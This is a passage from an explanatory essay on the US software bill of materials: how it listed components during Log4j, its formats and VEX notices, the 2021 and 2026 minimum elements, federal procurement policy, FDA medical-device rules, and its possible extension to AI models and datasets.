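# The US software bill of materials as a precedent for disclosing what AI models are built from

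## What a software bill of materials lists and how it is used

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. People often compare it to the ingredients list on packaged food. The US government has promoted SBOMs since 2021, mainly so that organisations can quickly find out whether software they run contains a component with a known security flaw. Governments and standards bodies now want similar inventories for AI systems, with models and datasets among the components, and are using the SBOM as a template. Whether that works depends a good deal on what SBOMs are used for and what conditions they need to be useful.

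### Why a buyer may not know what is inside a product

Developers write only some of the code they ship. For routine jobs such as keeping logs, reading dates or opening encrypted connections, they use libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that somebody else maintains, often for free. Each library is a component of the product, and libraries use other libraries. For example, a payroll program might use a library that produces PDF reports, and that library might use another one for logging. The logging library is then a transitive dependency of the payroll program, meaning that the program relies on it through another component. The payroll developers never chose it and may not know it is there, because their tools fetch the whole chain automatically.

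In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library for the programming language Java, showed how far down such a chain a problem can sit. An attacker who got certain text into a program's log could make the program fetch and run the attacker's code. Google (2021) searched Maven Central, the most important public repository of Java packages, and found 35,863 packages that depended on the affected code, over 8% of the repository. Only about 7,000 of them depended on Log4j directly. The library was more than one level down for more than 80% of the packages, five levels down for a majority, and as many as nine levels down for some. Google later cut the total to a little over 17,000, about 4%, after it became clear that the flaw was in the package log4j-core and not in its companion log4j-api. The depth figures come from the larger count, so they are better evidence of how deep dependencies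 run in Java software generally than of how deep this flaw lay.

A buyer has less information than Google had, because Maven Central is open to anyone, whereas a commercial product usually arrives as compiled code with no record of where its parts came from. The volunteers who maintain Log4j could not help, since they do not know who uses it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that nobody had a comprehensive list of the products that contained Log4j, and that common scanning methods had trouble finding it inside other components. Companies searched their own systems while they waited to hear from suppliers, who were searching too. One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian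 networks, ended up working with outside researchers to compile a public list of affected products, which is roughly the information a full set of SBOMs would have contained.

### The two file formats

An SBOM is of little use unless the buyer's software can read it, and most SBOMs come in one of two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) dates the first version of SPDX to August 2011, when companies were increasingly building products from other people's licensed modules and needed to track the license terms. The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that works on software security, released CycloneDX in March 2018 to help people trace vulnerabilities through a product's components. SPDX became an international standard in 2021, and CycloneDX did in 2024.

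The two formats still differ slightly because of their origins. SPDX can describe software as packages, files or snippets of a file, which helps someone who needs to know the licence on a single copied passage. Only the package level matters for a basic SBOM, according to the SPDX project's guide. A CycloneDX file is built around a list of components, each with a type such as "library" or "firmware", and can also include notices about vulnerabilities. Both formats have since gained entries for models and datasets. For a buyer of ordinary software, the choice hardly matters, because the two formats hold the same core fields and tools can convert one into the other.

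### From a published flaw to an answer

Take an invented payroll program, PayDesk 3.2, which uses an invented report library, ReportKit 5.0, which in turn uses Log4j. The producer of PayDesk generates the SBOM with a tool, ideally at the moment of the build, when the source code becomes a working program. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the first US baseline for SBOMs, recommended this timing because the build can pull in a slightly different version of a component than the source code would lead one to expect. In CycloneDX form, part of the file might look like this:

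```json
"components": [
  {
    "type": "library",
    "bom-ref": "log4j-core-2.14.1",
    "group": "org.apache.logging.log4j",
    "name": "log4j-core",
    "version": "2.14.1",
    "purl": "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1"
  }
],
"dependencies": [
  { "ref": "paydesk-3.2", "dependsOn": ["reportkit-5.0"] },
  { "ref": "reportkit-5.0", "dependsOn": ["log4j-core-2.14.1"] }
]
```

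The `purl`, or package URL, combines the repository, publisher, name and version in one string that a program can look up. CycloneDX's *Identify Known Vulnerabilities* shows that an entry can also include other identifiers, such as a CPE, a name in the scheme used by the US government's vulnerability database. The `dependencies` block records which components depend on which, so a reader can see that Log4j came in through ReportKit and that a repair may have to wait for ReportKit's maintainers.

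The producer may ship this file with the program or post it at a web address for that version. The buyer stores it with the SBOMs for its other software. Each new release needs a new SBOM, because a buyer who updates the program but not the SBOM will search a list that doesn't match the installed version.

When somebody finds a flaw, it gets its own number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known flaws, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one. The Log4j flaw became CVE-2021-44228 on 10 December 2021. Its public record, the CVE Program's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), gives a severity score of 10, the highest possible, and lists the affected versions, starting at 2.0-beta9.

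The buyer's tool now compares the component and versions in the record with every stored SBOM. It flags PayDesk because version 2.14.1 of log4j-core is in the affected range. If the identifiers are exact, the search takes minutes, whereas the departments of 2021 took weeks. A tool that looked for anything named "log4j" would also flag products that contain only the harmless log4j-api, and Google's correction suggests how many false alarms that could cause. In the CVE record, the prose description includes versions "through 2.15.0", but the machine-readable list marks 2.15.0 as unaffected. (Version 2.15.0 switched the dangerous feature off by default, and 2.16.0 removed it.) Further flaws in Log4j were found within three weeks, with fixes in versions 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1. Each flaw required another search, which takes less work with stored SBOMs than by hand.

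A match tells the buyer that the vulnerable code is in the product. An attacker may still have no way to reach it. The build process may have stripped out the affected part, the program may never call it, or some other safeguard may stand in front. To pass this on, a supplier can issue a notice in a scheme called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), which CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) defines as indicating the status of a product or component with respect to a vulnerability. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) allows four answers:

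- **Not affected:** the buyer need do nothing about this flaw.
- **Affected:** the supplier recommends some action.
- **Fixed:** this version contains a repair.
- **Under investigation:** the supplier does not know yet.

For PayDesk, the notice might read as follows, on the pattern of CycloneDX sample files:

```json
"vulnerabilities": [
  {
    "id": "CVE-2021-44228",
    "analysis": {
      "state": "not_affected",
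      "justification": "code_not_reachable",
      "detail": "PayDesk never calls the part of ReportKit that uses Log4j."
    },
    "affects": [ { "ref": "paydesk-3.2" } ]
  }
]
```

NTIA recommended keeping such notices separate from the SBOM. The list of parts in PayDesk 3.2 will never change, but what people know about the flaws in those parts changes from week to week. With the two kept separate, a buyer may receive the list but never the notice. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes issuing one as a business decision for most suppliers. Without a notice, the buyer has to investigate or patch every match. Even when a supplier does answer "not affected", that answer is only as reliable as the supplier's analysis, which the buyer usually cannot repeat.

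Log4j did not prove the worth of SBOMs. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used them, and none reported having used SBOMs to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board attributed the difficulty to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and, as a result, a lack of automation on the buyer's side. The first US baseline was also only five months old at the time. The PayDesk story therefore describes how the system should work, not what anyone did in 2021. Sonatype's *SBOM, VDR, and Maven* reports that the Log4j project has since published a CycloneDX SBOM with every release from version 2.22.0 on.

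A flawed component still has to be fixed after it is found. Google noted that fewer than half of the Java packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever received a fix, and that when a flaw is deep in a chain of dependencies, the packages above it have to be updated one level at a time.

### The minimum elements of 2021 and 2026

A common baseline is supposed to fix the inconsistent fields that the Board complained about. NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) set out seven data fields. On 29 July 2026, CISA, with other US agencies and partners in thirteen countries, replaced them with seventeen in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Neither edition by itself requires anyone to produce an SBOM.

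| Field in 2026 | What it records | Field in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Component Producer | Who created the component | Supplier Name |
| Component Name | The producer's name for it | Component Name |
| Component Version | Which release it is | Version of the Component |
| Component Identifiers | Look-up keys such as a purl or CPE | Other Unique Identifiers |
| Component Dependency Relationship | Which component needs which | Dependency Relationship |
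| Component Hash Value | A short value computed from the executable file | – |
| Component Hash Algorithm | The method used to compute the hash | – |
| Component License | The licence terms | – |
| SBOM Author | Who made the SBOM | Author of SBOM Data |
| SBOM Timestamp | When the author last changed it | Timestamp |
| SBOM Author Signature | A digital signature on the SBOM | – |
| SBOM Version | Which edition of the SBOM it is | – |
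| SBOM Generation Context | Whether the author made it before, during or after the build | – |
| SBOM Tool Name | The tool that generated it | – |
| SBOM Tool Version | The version of that tool | – |
| SBOM Data Format Name | SPDX, CycloneDX or another format | – |
| SBOM Data Format Version | The version of that format | – |

Seven of the ten new fields describe the SBOM itself, and the other three describe the software. This emphasis reflects five years of experience with inconsistent lists. Two tools can produce different lists for the same program, and so can one tool run before and after the build. Readers need to know which tool made each list, and when, to tell why two lists differ. The signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is correct.

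The hash is the most useful of the three fields about the software. It changes if any part of the file changes, so a buyer can compare the value in the SBOM with that of a trusted copy and confirm that the component is exactly the one named. NTIA recommended hashes in 2021 but did not make them part of the minimum. CISA also renamed "supplier" as "producer", because people had been unsure whether a company that only distributes a component counted as its supplier. It dropped SWID tags, a third format that NTIA had accepted, because they lacked users and tools. No field in either edition records how well a component was tested or whether it is safe to use, so those judgements have to rely on other sources.

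### Complete lists, missing entries and declared gaps

The larger change in 2026 is to the rules for filling in the fields. In 2021 NTIA asked for at least every top-level component, with enough detail for a reader to trace the rest. It expected that many producers could not get deeper information from their own suppliers. Under that rule, the maker of PayDesk could list ReportKit without listing the components inside it, and a buyer searching for log4j-core would find nothing. Google found the flawed library more than one level down in four out of five affected packages, so a top-level list would have missed most cases.

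CISA now asks for all components, including transitive dependencies. The rule also states "There is no minimum depth", but this probably does not permit producers to stop early, since CISA describes the old top-level rule in the appendix as a concession to the tools of 2021 and not a statement of what buyers need. A producer may link to its components' SBOMs instead of copying them in, provided the recipient can open every link. It may also leave out files that are not code.

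Full coverage matters because it lets a buyer draw conclusions from a missing entry. CISA writes that if an SBOM does not list the component with a newly reported flaw, the recipient should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. This may be an SBOM's most valuable use on the day a flaw is disclosed, because an organisation with several hundred products could set most of them aside at once and focus on the rest. NTIA called this use "prove the negative" in 2021, but treated it as possible only with a complete or nearly complete list.

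However, this inference can fail without warning. A matching entry prompts someone to look, but a component that the tool missed produces the same empty search result as one that is not there. An identifier in an unexpected form can have the same effect. So can copied code, because a developer who pastes in a flawed function from another project copies the flaw without the project's name. CISA advises recording such code as if it were a separate copy of the original project, which relies on the developer remembering where it came from. CISA left methods for checking completeness out of the minimum elements, and suggested only that buyers might use tools that analyse the finished program to look for unlisted components. The "should" in the rule therefore describes what a good SBOM would permit, rather than a finding about the SBOMs that companies provide.

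A producer that does not fill in a required field now has to state why. In 2021 the corresponding rule, "known unknowns", covered only the dependency chain. Authors had to distinguish a component with no further dependencies from one whose dependencies they did not know. The 2026 rule covers every field, and authors must say whether they do not know the information or are withholding it. A buyer can press for withheld information, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. If the information is unknown, the producer has shipped something it could not trace, and the buyer has to wait until the producer finds out. CISA wants authors to have a process for questions about redacted security information, and buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if it withholds essential data about components.

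NTIA had told readers to assume that dependency data was incomplete unless the author affirmed otherwise, but the 2026 text drops this safeguard. CISA justifies its stricter treatment of errors by pointing to improvements in the quality of SBOM data since 2021. If an author now omits a component without declaring a gap, the list looks complete to the buyer, who should be able to rely on it under the rule on missing entries.

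### The parts of an AI system

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, including the libraries that train and run the model, and an ordinary SBOM can list those. But the model itself consists of weights, which are numbers learned by running a training program over a dataset of text, images or other examples. Many developers start with an existing trained model, called a base model, and train it further on additional data to make a fine-tune. The base model is then a little like a library inside a program, except that further training usually changes the weights, so their hash no longer matches the original. Some developers let customers download the weights. Others offer a hosted model, which customers use over a network without receiving the weights, so they have no file to inspect or hash. For online software in general, NTIA recommended in 2021 only that providers assert that they keep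 an internal SBOM, since customers could not patch the service anyway. CISA applies its seventeen fields to AI software but adds none for AI. Because an SBOM may leave out files that are not code, one that lists every library but omits the weights and training data could arguably satisfy the coverage rule. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is the same kind of inventory but also lists models, datasets and training information.

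## What US federal rules required from 2021 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds breach came to light. Russian hackers had broken into the systems where SolarWinds built its network management software, which many federal agencies used. The former White House official Nick Leiserson (2025) recounts in *F5, SolarWinds, and the Lethargy of the FAR Council* that the hackers added malicious instructions at the end of the build without changing the source code, so customers installed a back door along with an ordinary update. A component list generated from the source code would have looked the same before and after the attack. Most of the order's section on software covers how companies protect and check their development work, and only a few lines cover SBOMs.

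### From the executive order to a vendor

In *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, to issue guidance on securing the software supply chain. He named ten subjects for it to cover. The seventh, which is the main SBOM clause, was "providing a purchaser a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for each product", either directly or on a public website.

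This clause obliged NIST to write about SBOMs. It did not oblige any company to supply one, because an executive order instructs government departments and has to work through them to reach a private firm. The order set out how that was meant to happen:

1. The Commerce Department publishes minimum elements for an SBOM within 60 days, and NIST issues its guidance.
2. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, takes "appropriate steps" to make agencies follow the guidance for newly bought software.
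3. The Secretary of Homeland Security recommends contract language to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council (FAR Council), which writes the government's common purchasing rules.
4. The FAR Council reviews the recommendations and amends the rules "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
5. After a final rule, agencies remove software that does not meet it from their standing purchase contracts.

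A vendor removed from those contracts would lose a main route to federal sales. But agencies could not remove products until the FAR Council had finished a rule, and the order gave the council no deadline for it. Agencies could also ask OMB for more time or, in exceptional circumstances, for a waiver.

### The 2022 memorandum: "must" for attestations, "may" for SBOMs

On 14 September 2022, OMB director Shalanda Young issued *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), a memorandum usually called M-22-18. It required agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to secure development practices. An attestation is a producer's signed statement that it follows certain practices; it does not list components. The memorandum covered software that producers developed or substantially updated after it was issued, including cloud services, but not software that agencies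 wrote for themselves.

On SBOMs the wording is much weaker. An SBOM "may be required by the agency in solicitation requirements", depending on how critical the software is or on the agency's own judgement. The same memorandum therefore set up two quite different regimes:

| | Attestation | SBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agency have to get one? | Yes, before using the software | Only if the agency chooses to require it |
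| Deadline for collecting it | 270 days for critical software, 365 days for the rest | None |
| Content | Practices that OMB takes from NIST's guidance | A component list in one of the formats NTIA accepted |
| If the producer cannot supply it | The producer names the missing practices, explains how it limits the risk and submits a plan | Not addressed |
| Who keeps it | The agency, unless the producer posts it publicly | The same |

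The memorandum's sentence on SBOMs lets each agency choose whether to ask for them. Young's more general order to comply with all of NIST's guidance could be read as requiring SBOMs, since Biden had told NIST to cover them in it, but a specific provision normally prevails over a general one. The memorandum's summary of deadlines also includes collecting attestations but not collecting SBOMs. Industry read the memorandum the same way. Two months later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) and four other associations told senators that OMB "is allowing agencies to request SBOMs".

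An agency that chose to require SBOMs could limit which work vendors competed for without one. In December 2022 the State Department invited bids for a contract called Evolve. According to text quoted by Energy Central (2022), bidders had to agree to third-party testing "and/or" an SBOM on request. They also had to acknowledge that they "may not" be eligible to compete for certain task orders until the government had received, evaluated and accepted the required SBOM information. A company could therefore face a binding SBOM condition that federal policy did not require the department to set, though the wording makes it hard to tell how binding this one was. "And/or" might let a vendor offer testing instead, and "may not" does not clearly exclude vendors without an accepted SBOM.

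### Section 6722 of the House defence bill

Congress considered a much stricter rule at about the same time. On 20 October 2021 the House of Representatives passed the *DHS Software Supply Chain Risk Management Act of 2021*, by 412 votes to 2 according to Defense Daily's *House Passes DHS Software Supply Chain Bill*. It concerned only the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would have had to issue guidance requiring every bidder for an information or communications technology contract to submit a planned bill of materials with its bid. Companies with existing contracts would have submitted theirs on request, and both groups would have had to send updates when the list changed.

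Besides the list, the bill required each contractor to certify that every item on it was free from all known vulnerabilities or defects affecting the security of the end product, as recorded in the government's National Vulnerability Database or any other database that DHS chose. The contractor then had to report each flaw that was found, with a plan to mitigate or repair it.

In July 2022 the House included the proposal in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2023, as IT Brew's *Industry groups push back against new rules for federal software vendors* (2022) describes. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often attach other proposals to it. The new provision was section 6722, and the passages Federal News Network quoted from it match the 2021 bill. It would have required vendors to one department to provide the list as a condition of winning a contract.

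On the day OMB issued M-22-18, four trade associations asked the Senate to remove the SBOM language from the NDAA. They called it "vague" and "internally inconsistent", according to FedScoop's *Software supply chain amendment omitted from NDAA text*. They could not tell whether the bill of materials covered only software or hardware too. The 2021 bill defines it as the parts and components of an end product or service, which probably includes hardware. The associations also thought it contradictory to have vendors certify that a product had no known flaws and then submit a plan for repairing them. They warned that this could prevent DHS from buying nearly any of the latest and most secure technology. They added that some known flaws are low-risk or impossible to exploit, and that vendors reasonably leave those alone.

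The certification requirement was a defect in the proposal. A large product may contain hundreds of components, and at any time some of them are likely to have entries in the vulnerability database. Read literally, the text would have required a vendor to certify something false and then describe the exceptions. But the bill covers only flaws "affecting the security of the end product", so a supplier could argue that a flaw in code its program never calls does not count. A VEX notice of "not affected" records this judgement. Even so, section 6722 would have made the supplier certify it to the government as a condition of a contract, when the first guidance on VEX was only months old and the tools for it were new. Requiring the list and the notices without the certificate would have avoided most of this objection.

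The associations' other argument was that neither suppliers nor agencies were ready, and they cited the Cyber Safety Review Board's complaints about inconsistent fields in existing SBOMs. This argument would have applied to any SBOM law in 2022. The Senate's defence bill had its own SBOM provision, section 1627, which would have made the Defense Department set requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its partners objected again, because they feared that DHS and the Defense Department would end up with different rules for the same products. They preferred OMB's government-wide approach. They also disliked the comparison with a food label, because packaged food stays the same after production while software keeps changing. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it is more a reason to issue a new SBOM with each release than a reason not to issue one.

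The armed services committees released the final bill in December 2022 without section 6722, and FedScoop reported that it contained no SBOM requirements. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, one of the associations that had written in, said removing the section would help government and industry develop a standardised approach. The removal left SBOM requirements to the executive branch.

### The attestation form of 2024

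M-22-18 set 11 June 2023 as its first deadline, for attestations on critical software. Two days before that date, OMB postponed the deadline with a second memorandum, M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023). Producers had no standard form to sign yet, so the update gave agencies three months from the form's approval to collect attestations for critical software and six months for all other software.

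M-23-16 does not mention SBOMs, but it explains how OMB thought about components. Agencies had to collect an attestation from the producer of the finished product, but not from the makers of the libraries inside it, because OMB considered the finished product's producer "best positioned to ensure its security". Under this policy, the buyer relied on the producer to have examined the components, whereas an SBOM lets the buyer examine them itself.

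The second memorandum was stricter about producers that could not attest. An agency could keep using the software if it found the producer's explanation and plan satisfactory and applied to OMB for an extension. Otherwise, the agency had to stop using the software. The policy therefore included a sanction, but it applied to missing attestations.

On 11 March 2024 CISA released the final form, with an online repository where producers could upload it, according to the page for CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024). An earlier draft had warned producers that agencies might ask them for further documents "such as a Software Bill of Materials". TechTarget's *CISA software supply chain security form omits SBOMs* (2024) reported that the final version dropped that sentence and had only a space for optional attachments. A CISA spokesperson said that the agency still supported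 SBOMs but did not explain the omission. The change made little legal difference, because M-22-18 still allowed agencies to ask for SBOMs. But Katie Norton, an analyst at IDC, was concerned because she thought companies needed some incentive before many more of them would adopt SBOMs.

The version of the form used by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, is *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024). In it, a chief executive or an authorised employee states "to the best of my knowledge" that the company consistently follows four groups of practices: developing software in secure environments; making a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy; checking for vulnerabilities before each release and running a programme through which outsiders can report them; and maintaining provenance, meaning records of origin,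 for its own code and for third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible". A company that actually keeps such records has much of what it needs to generate an SBOM, but the form did not require it to show the records to anyone.

A deliberately false statement on the form could be a crime under the general federal law on false statements. This was the main protection against careless signing, because agencies were poorly placed to check the statements. Leiserson writes that several inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal agencies, found deficiencies in how their agencies collected and reviewed the forms. TechTarget quoted Charles Jones of the security company ReversingLabs as saying that written attestation without evidence or testing does very little to manage risk.

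### The 2024 audit

In April 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its review of the executive order, *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions*. GAO found that agencies had fully completed 49 of the 55 requirements and partly completed five, and that one did not apply. They had completed 16 of the 17 requirements in the section on the software supply chain.

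These figures measure whether agencies completed government-wide leadership and oversight tasks, not whether they complied with SBOM policy. GAO started with 115 provisions in the order and kept only those that assigned an agency such a task, such as publishing a definition or issuing guidance. None of the 17 software requirements is about SBOMs, so an agency that had never received one would not have lowered the score. GAO counted OMB's duty to make agencies follow NIST's guidance as complete, and the relevant action it describes is that OMB issued M-22-18.

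The one unfinished software task was CISA's: it was supposed to give agencies a list of the categories of software that count as critical. It had drafted the list with OMB and NIST but had not issued it, because it doubted that its data were complete and worried about how agencies and companies would interpret the list. It missed its own target of September 2023 and had not set another. M-22-18 listed criticality first among the reasons an agency could demand an SBOM. Without CISA's list, an agency that wanted to demand one for that reason had to work out from the definition of critical software which of its products qualified.

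### Procurement rules and the orders of 2025

An OMB memorandum binds agencies, so the government usually sets rules for contractors across all agencies through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchases. On 3 October 2023, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA published a draft that would have added SBOM requirements to the FAR, *Federal Acquisition Regulation: Cyber Threat and Incident Reporting and Information Sharing* (2023). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, contractors would have had to develop and maintain an SBOM for any software used in performing a contract. This goes further than the executive order, which covered software that the government buys, because the draft seems to include programs that a contractor uses for its work but never delivers to the agency.

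The drafters placed the SBOM duty in a rule on reporting cyber incidents, next to duties to preserve data and cooperate with investigators. This makes some sense, since investigators trying to find out how attackers got in will want to know what software the contractor was running. But the placement also tied SBOMs to some contentious requirements, including a duty to report an incident within eight hours.

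Leiserson uses the FAR Council's published agendas to trace delays that began well before the draft. The council first planned to release the draft in February 2022, then in August, then in December, and finally released it in October 2023. It took comments until February 2024 and assigned a staff report due in April, but the report was still pending in December 2025. A separate case, meant to cover most of the order's requirements on secure software development, had not produced a draft by then, and the council expected one in June 2026.

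Meanwhile, two presidents changed the policy that the rules were meant to carry out. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144. As Leiserson summarises it, the order rejected self-attestation as inadequate and required vendors to provide "artifacts", meaning documents that demonstrate their compliance. It gave the FAR Council 150 days to put this requirement into contracts. OMB had earlier counted SBOMs among such artifacts, so agencies might have collected more SBOMs as a result, although the requirement was meant to prove secure practices rather than list components. In June 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which struck out these contracting provisions as "unproven and burdensome". Trump did not change Executive Order 14028, which contains the 2021 SBOM clause.

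The draft rule on incident reporting also survived. The law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army's Janus Program* (2026) that the latest regulatory agenda listed it at the final-rule stage, with a target of September 2026, but that the government had not yet published the text. The firm warned that the final rule might differ from the draft. Contractors' SBOM duty may end up in a different rule or be dropped. In June 2026 the council proposed a revised Part 40 of the FAR, which would combine several pending rulemakings on cybersecurity and supply chains, according to another law firm, Pillsbury. Procurement lawyers told Starks, for *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026), that the related rules on sensitive government data could arrive by the end of the year but might take until the end of Trump's term.

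More than five years after the order, the general duty on contractors was still a proposal. Without a final rule, agencies had nothing to enforce under the clause requiring them to remove non-compliant software from their contracts.

### The 2026 rescission

On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew both of its earlier memoranda and replaced them with M-26-05, which is little more than a page long. In the new memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Russell Vought (2026) wrote that M-22-18 had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that it kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs and did not address insecure hardware.

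Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop their own policies for checking it. Most of the rest of the memorandum is optional. An agency may keep using the attestation form, and it may also adopt contract terms that require a producer to provide "a current software bill of materials (SBOM) upon request".

This made attestations, which had been compulsory, optional. SBOMs had already been optional, so their legal position barely changed. If anything, OMB's advice on them became slightly more practical. Agencies now had a model for the contract term, and its word "current" addresses the problem of a list that no longer matches the installed version. Vought also referred agencies to CISA's new minimum elements, which were still a draft.

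According to a footnote, an agency that adopts the contract term for a cloud platform should specify that the producer must provide an SBOM "of the runtime production environment". That is the software actually running when customers use the service, which may differ from what the producer listed at the time of the build. In 2021 NTIA let online providers just assert that they kept an SBOM internally, but under the footnote they would have to give it to the agency. The footnote applies only where an agency has chosen to ask, but it is based on the view that a component list is useful to a customer even when the provider does all the patching. Companies also offer hosted AI models as online services, so an agency might try the same term on one of them. It would probably learn which libraries the service runs on but not much about the model, because M-26-05 doesn't mention models or datasets.

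### Was the attestation burdensome?

Vought gave no figures for the burden. The government's estimate, which GSA printed on the form, was 3 hours and 20 minutes per response, including reading the instructions and gathering the data. A producer could submit one form for the whole company, and the attestation stayed valid for later versions unless the company's practices changed.

The software industry group SAFECode replied to the memorandum that it "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome". Its main complaint had been that OMB asked for only some of the practices in NIST's framework. SAFECode argued that companies with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements and only had to state that they did, without writing a report to prove it. It also expected the new policy to create work, because one attestation was valid for the entire government under M-22-18, whereas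 now each agency might write its own requirements and expect a package of documents to match.

This is good evidence about paperwork at companies that already had such a programme. A small vendor without one had to spend much more, because it had to change how it developed software before anyone could honestly sign the form. Neither the official estimate nor SAFECode's reply covers that cost. But a vendor that paid to separate build systems or check code for flaws was spending money on security, as Vought wanted companies to do. The description "software accounting" fits the form, which took an afternoon to complete, but not that security work.

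The charge that the policy was "unproven" is harder to answer, because neither SAFECode nor Vought offered any measurement of whether it made software safer. SAFECode offered only the kind of experience its members have. The policy also had little time to show results. According to TechTarget, agencies had to have attestations for all covered software by 11 September 2024, about sixteen months before OMB withdrew the requirement. Some agencies were collecting and reviewing the attestations poorly.

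None of this settles whether SBOMs are useful. M-22-18 never required agencies to collect them, so they can account for little of the burden it imposed. The memorandum that criticized M-22-18 also suggested SBOMs as a contract term. SAFECode's reply concerns only the attestation, so it is not a defense of SBOMs.

### Enforcement

The government's main legal tool against contractors who misstate their security is the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money, with penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Starks reports that the government has increasingly used the law in cases over poor cybersecurity since 2022. A contractor could face such a case if its contract required an accurate SBOM and it knowingly supplied a false one, or none, while continuing to bill. It would be much harder for the government to use the law against a company that left a component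 off a list it had published voluntarily.

It is unclear whether that has ever happened. Neither Leiserson's history of the policy nor the Morgan Lewis update on enforcement mentions a penalty, refusal to buy or False Claims Act case over an SBOM, but neither was a search for such cases. The Morgan Lewis update does describe GSA's recent announcement of more than $13 billion in suspected procurement fraud, including false claims about cybersecurity. GSA named no contractors or contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the cases involves an SBOM. If an agency chose another supplier because a bidder had no SBOM, there might be no public record of that either.

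### What "mandate" can mean here

The attestation requirement bound agencies, and in practice their suppliers, until January 2026. For SBOMs, federal policy encouraged their use and let agencies demand them, but did not impose a general mandate. Biden's order told officials to create a requirement, and they created part of it. A vendor had to provide an SBOM only when an agency wrote that into a contract, as the State Department did, at least on paper, in Evolve.

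Most of the companies that produced SBOMs after 2021 were not required to, so the number and quality of those SBOMs can't show whether compulsory disclosure works. The Army's purchasing policy and the rules for medical devices are a better test, because under them a seller may need a component list to make the sale.

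## Where a component list is a condition of sale

Three sets of rules go further than the general federal policy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States, has required an SBOM for new internet-capable devices since 2023. In August 2024, the US Army told its purchasing offices to demand SBOMs in new contracts. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require one for most products that contain software from December 2027. The little evidence about the lists companies submit under such rules comes almost entirely from the FDA's requirement.

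### Section 524B and the devices it covers

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, the same month it dropped section 6722 from the defence bill. *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, as the section is titled in the U.S. Code, requires a company that applies to market a "cyber device" to submit a plan for handling flaws found after sale, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and release patches. The company must also give the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes FDA, a "software bill of materials" that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The statute puts this duty directly on the company, which Executive Order 14028 could not do because it could only instruct officials.

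A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has some technical feature that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA interprets the internet connection condition broadly, to include devices with Bluetooth or even a USB port that only a service technician uses, because a device that can connect may end up connected even if its maker didn't intend it. Few electronic devices with software are likely to fall outside this definition, although the Secretary may publish a list of exempt types.

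The duty applies to submissions made on or after 29 March 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A hospital scanner that FDA authorised before then needs no SBOM until its maker changes it in a way that requires FDA's review. The maker must then submit one, even if the change has nothing to do with security. When a maker adopts a new sterilisation method, for example, FDA accepts short summaries in place of most other cybersecurity documents but still asks for the SBOM.

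FDA's guidance explains what the list should contain. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency reissued the guidance in February 2026, mainly to replace references to its old quality rules. The baseline is still an NTIA document from October 2021, since CISA's seventeen fields came out five months after the reissue. FDA wants the list to include a device's components and their dependencies. It also asks whether anyone still maintains each component and when support for it will end, two facts that neither NTIA nor CISA made part of the minimum. Hospitals often use equipment for many years, so a library that nobody will repair is a problem even if it has no known flaw on the day of sale.

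FDA also says manufacturers should identify every known vulnerability in the device and its components, with a risk assessment and a description of the safeguards for each. Section 6722 of the defence bill would have made vendors certify that their products had no known vulnerabilities. FDA requests much the same information, but a company can answer truthfully when its product contains a harmless flaw, so the trade associations' best objection to the bill does not apply.

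The statute requires manufacturers to give the list to the government but does not mention hospitals or the public. FDA addresses part of this gap through labelling, which in device law includes manuals and other information for users. Its nonbinding guidance recommends that manufacturers give users a machine-readable SBOM and keep it available "on a continuous basis", for example through an online portal.

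### How FDA can stop a sale

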